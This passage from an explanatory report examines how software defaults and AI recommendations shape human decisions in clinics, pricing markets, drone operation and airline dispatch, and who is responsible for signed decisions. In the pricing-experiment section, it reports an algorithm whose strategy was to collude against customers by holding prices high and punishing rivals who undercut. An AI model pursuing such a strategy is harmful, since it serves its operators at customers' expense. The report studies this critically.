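Defaults can also influence weightier decisions. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a network of cancer clinics. An algorithm identified 562 patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. In clinics randomly assigned to the new system, the software ordered a palliative consultation by default, and clinicians had to justify opting out. There, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. The share who received systemic therapy, such as chemotherapy, near the end of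 life was 6%, compared with 16% under usual care.

The trial combined a default with a required justification, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Even with both, more than half of the patients had no consultation. Clinicians may have opted out, or patients may have declined or become too ill to attend. A default makes it easier to place an order, but somebody still has to carry it out.

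Defaults work partly because people do not notice them. *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons after their record system's default number of opioid doses fell from 30 to 12. None knew about the change, yet ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of those ten were sure they had not. Some surgeons said keeping the default was quicker than changing it, while others took it as a sign of what was appropriate.

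If a hospital chose a bad default number, prescribers could let it into prescriptions through the same inattention. The contrail researchers' idea of eventually showing dispatchers only plans that take contrails into account would work in a similar way, so dispatchers could also accept plans based on a faulty contrail forecast.

### Letting the software act

Some companies go further and let the software act unless a person intervenes. In the car-parts experiment described earlier, buyers' vetoes raised profits on new products but lowered them overall, so a company with similar results could allow vetoes only for new products.

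Operators may resist giving up that much control. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play sellers in a laboratory market, where the cheaper of two sellers got all the customers. A third set prices alone, a third could ask for an algorithm's advice, and the rest could let it set their prices for a whole game. On average, 82% of those offered an adviser chose to use it, but only 53% of those who could hand over their pricing did so. Both figures fell as people gained experience.

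People who agree to receive advice may not follow it. The algorithm's strategy was to keep prices at 4, the most profitable level for both sellers, and briefly punish a rival who undercut. When both sellers let the algorithm set their prices, the price stayed at 4. When it only advised, people often overrode it, and the average market price was about 2.2, lower than the 2.8 in markets with no algorithm. A firm that measured only adoption would have chosen advice, the design that did least for its profits. Customers were better off when people overrode the algorithm, because its strategy was to collude against them.

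The experiment also suggests a limit to defaults, which are likely to have the most effect where operators care least about the choice. The advised price was already filled in on the screen, but sellers replaced it because undercutting a rival brought an immediate gain. Doctors had no comparable reason to remove a platelet count.

Automation can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone can stop it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe algorithms that set prices by tracking competitors and offered a textbook for $23 million, or thousands of products for a penny each. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A veto helps only if a person notices the problem in time. A shop can correct a price within the hour, although it may have to honour the sales already made. An airline has less chance to correct a bad plan once the flight has left.

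Taking choices away also affects how people feel about their work. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to respond to an emergency. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants the AI had disabled all but four, two or one. People with only one action decided faster and more accurately. The study's design produced the gain in accuracy, because the remaining action was correct in every video except the last.

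Those people also felt less autonomous than people with all six actions, by about 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first emergency and about 0.9 points after the ninth. They found the task less meaningful too, although they were no less motivated. Ten short videos cannot show whether a professional would become careless or resign after a year of working this way. Allowing two actions prevented most of the loss of autonomy, which resembles the finding that people will accept a forecast they can change only slightly. But it also let people choose the wrong action again.

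### When people accept the wrong advice too

Much of what makes operators accept more good recommendations also makes them accept more bad ones. This would matter less if operators learned which recommendations to distrust by seeing the results, but two experiments with 223 physicians suggest that they may not.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

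Physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the lower rate, about 14 of the 30 "low" patients would recover, compared with 21 if physicians had treated them all. The harm came from withholding a drug that worked, which a hospital might miss if it looked only for dangerous treatments.

The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing: 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They gave its effectiveness average ratings of 68 and 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0.

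Following the advice made the error harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. Physicians rated the drug's effect on this group at 69.5, when the correct rating was 50. For "low" patients, more of whom went untreated, the average rating was 51, which was nearly correct. But a lack of untreated patients cannot fully explain the error, because in the second experiment the average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and still thought the drug worked on them.

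The experiments had no group without labels, so they cannot show how much of the belief in a useless drug came from the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The difference between the two kinds of patient is firmer evidence of the AI's influence, because only the label distinguished them. The task was artificial, however, because physicians had no medical history, test results or colleagues to consult, and nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. Vinas and colleagues note that physicians might have given more weight to the results if the AI had come with a warning that it was experimental. Physicians' attitudes towards AI made no detectable difference, so it is unclear whether hiring sceptics would have helped.

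### Prompts that make people question a plan

Designers can try to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept a recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

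People who had to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. They did significantly better than people who got the "what if" question, but not significantly better than people who got no question, so the results don't establish that looking for assumptions helps. Answering both questions was no better than looking for assumptions alone. People thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

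A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict even this. The order of the four groups is exactly reversed, with the assumptions group the least accurate. People also did better on plans with errors in this analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had mistakenly counted wrong answers as right. It would then support asking the assumptions question, even compared with asking no question. Until someone checks this, the study is a weak basis for adding such prompts to a dispatcher's screen.

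Participants did not report significantly more effort with the prompts, but they had about an hour for five tasks. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating. An organisation could save such prompts for cases where a mistake would be serious or the software's confidence is low.

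### How accurate a default has to be

Whether a default improves results depends on how often it is right and how many of its errors operators catch. Suppose doctors who choose a dose by themselves get it right for 80 of every 100 patients. The hospital then has its software fill in a dose, which doctors can change. Let a be the share of these defaults that are right and c the share of wrong ones that doctors notice and correct. If doctors leave all the right ones alone, the share of patients who get the right dose is

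a + (1 − a)c

If u is the share that doctors get right without the default, the default improves results only when

a > (u − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The middle column of the table applies this to the hospital, where u is 80%. The last column assumes that an uncorrected default does twice as much harm as a doctor's own mistake, perhaps because the software repeats the same error for many patients.

| Wrong defaults that doctors correct | Accuracy needed | Accuracy needed if default errors do twice the harm |
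|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 73% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 20% | 60% |

If doctors never correct the default, it has to be as accurate as they are to match their results working alone. If doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, and they correct half of the default's errors, the default only has to be right 60% of the time. In practice it usually has to be more accurate than that, because doctors also change some defaults that were right. If they wrongly change one in ten of those, the required accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

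The bigger risk is that c falls after the hospital introduces the default. Suppose the software is right 70% of the time. In a trial, attentive doctors correct half of its errors, so 85% of patients get the right dose, up from 80% without the default. A year later, busier doctors correct only a fifth of the errors, and 76% of patients get the right dose, which is worse than having no default. In the experiment described earlier that compared fluent explanations with confidence figures, people caught between 16% and 38% of an AI's mistakes. At those rates, the hospital's default would have to be right at least 68% to 76% of the time to match the original 80%, and more often if doctors also changed some correct doses to wrong ones.

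A hospital can measure c by inserting known errors into a training version of the software, but doctors may be more careful during an exercise than on a night shift. The hospital could instead have specialists review a random sample of defaults that doctors left unchanged.

Few trials supply every number the calculation needs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 AI-trained physicians received diagnostic advice from a language model. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9% for accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Because no group worked without advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was better or worse than none. The flawed advice did harm if unaided physicians would have scored 80%, but helped if they would have scored 70%.

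The airline's choice between the two defaults matters only when a dispatcher releases whatever plan is already selected. Suppose a good contrail plan is then worth $500 and a bad one costs $2,000 in delay and extra work. Making the contrail plan the default pays only if more than 80% of the unexamined plans are good, because at 80% the gains and losses are equal (0.8 × $500 = 0.2 × $2,000). If a bad plan costs only $500, more than half must be good. This calculation doesn't apply to plans that lead into dangerous turbulence, which the software would have to exclude before selecting a default.

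### Who answers for a signed decision

Organisations often keep a person in the process so that somebody remains responsible. Vinas and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act rules out fully autonomous AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and that people are expected to accept or reject the AI's output. Their experiments show that this may achieve little, since physicians who were free to reject the AI's labels, and had the evidence to do so, mostly accepted them.

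A signature shows that somebody approved a decision, but not that they had a real chance to judge it. Suppose a doctor has 20 minutes to approve 40 default orders, and a proper check takes three minutes. The doctor can check at most six, so the hospital has in effect decided that at least 34 orders will go out unchecked. If one of those harms a patient, the managers who set the timetable share the blame.

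Responsibility is less clear-cut for the surgeons with the new opioid default. They signed the prescriptions and could have changed the number of doses, which was on the screen. But someone else had set it to 12, and the surgeons did not know that anyone had made a choice. If the number had been harmful, it would have been fair to ask the surgeons why they had not read it, but fairer to ask the hospital who chose it and how they had tested it.

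In the drone experiment, the last emergency had no safe solution. Participants with only one available action could either click on it and watch the drone crash or do nothing. Faas and colleagues asked participants about responsibility after this crash but did not report the answers in the paper. Those answers would be useful because operators may start to resist the software if they feel responsible for outcomes they cannot influence, or stop checking it if they feel no responsibility.

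Selecting the contrail plan by default would give the software more influence over the decision, but the dispatcher would still share the same legal responsibility with the captain. A dispatcher who saw it that way might reject the default to be safe. If the airline also required a written reason for every rejection, the dispatcher might instead release plans that deserved a second look.

A fairer division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have known and done. The dispatcher would answer for ignoring a storm visible on the screen, or for releasing a plan despite a crew's report of rough air. The airline would answer for the choice of default, the workload and faults in the forecast that no dispatcher could have seen, and it could seek compensation from the supplier if the software did not perform as promised. To settle a dispute, investigators would need a log of which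 plan the software had selected, what the screen showed, how long the dispatcher had and how many other flights were waiting.
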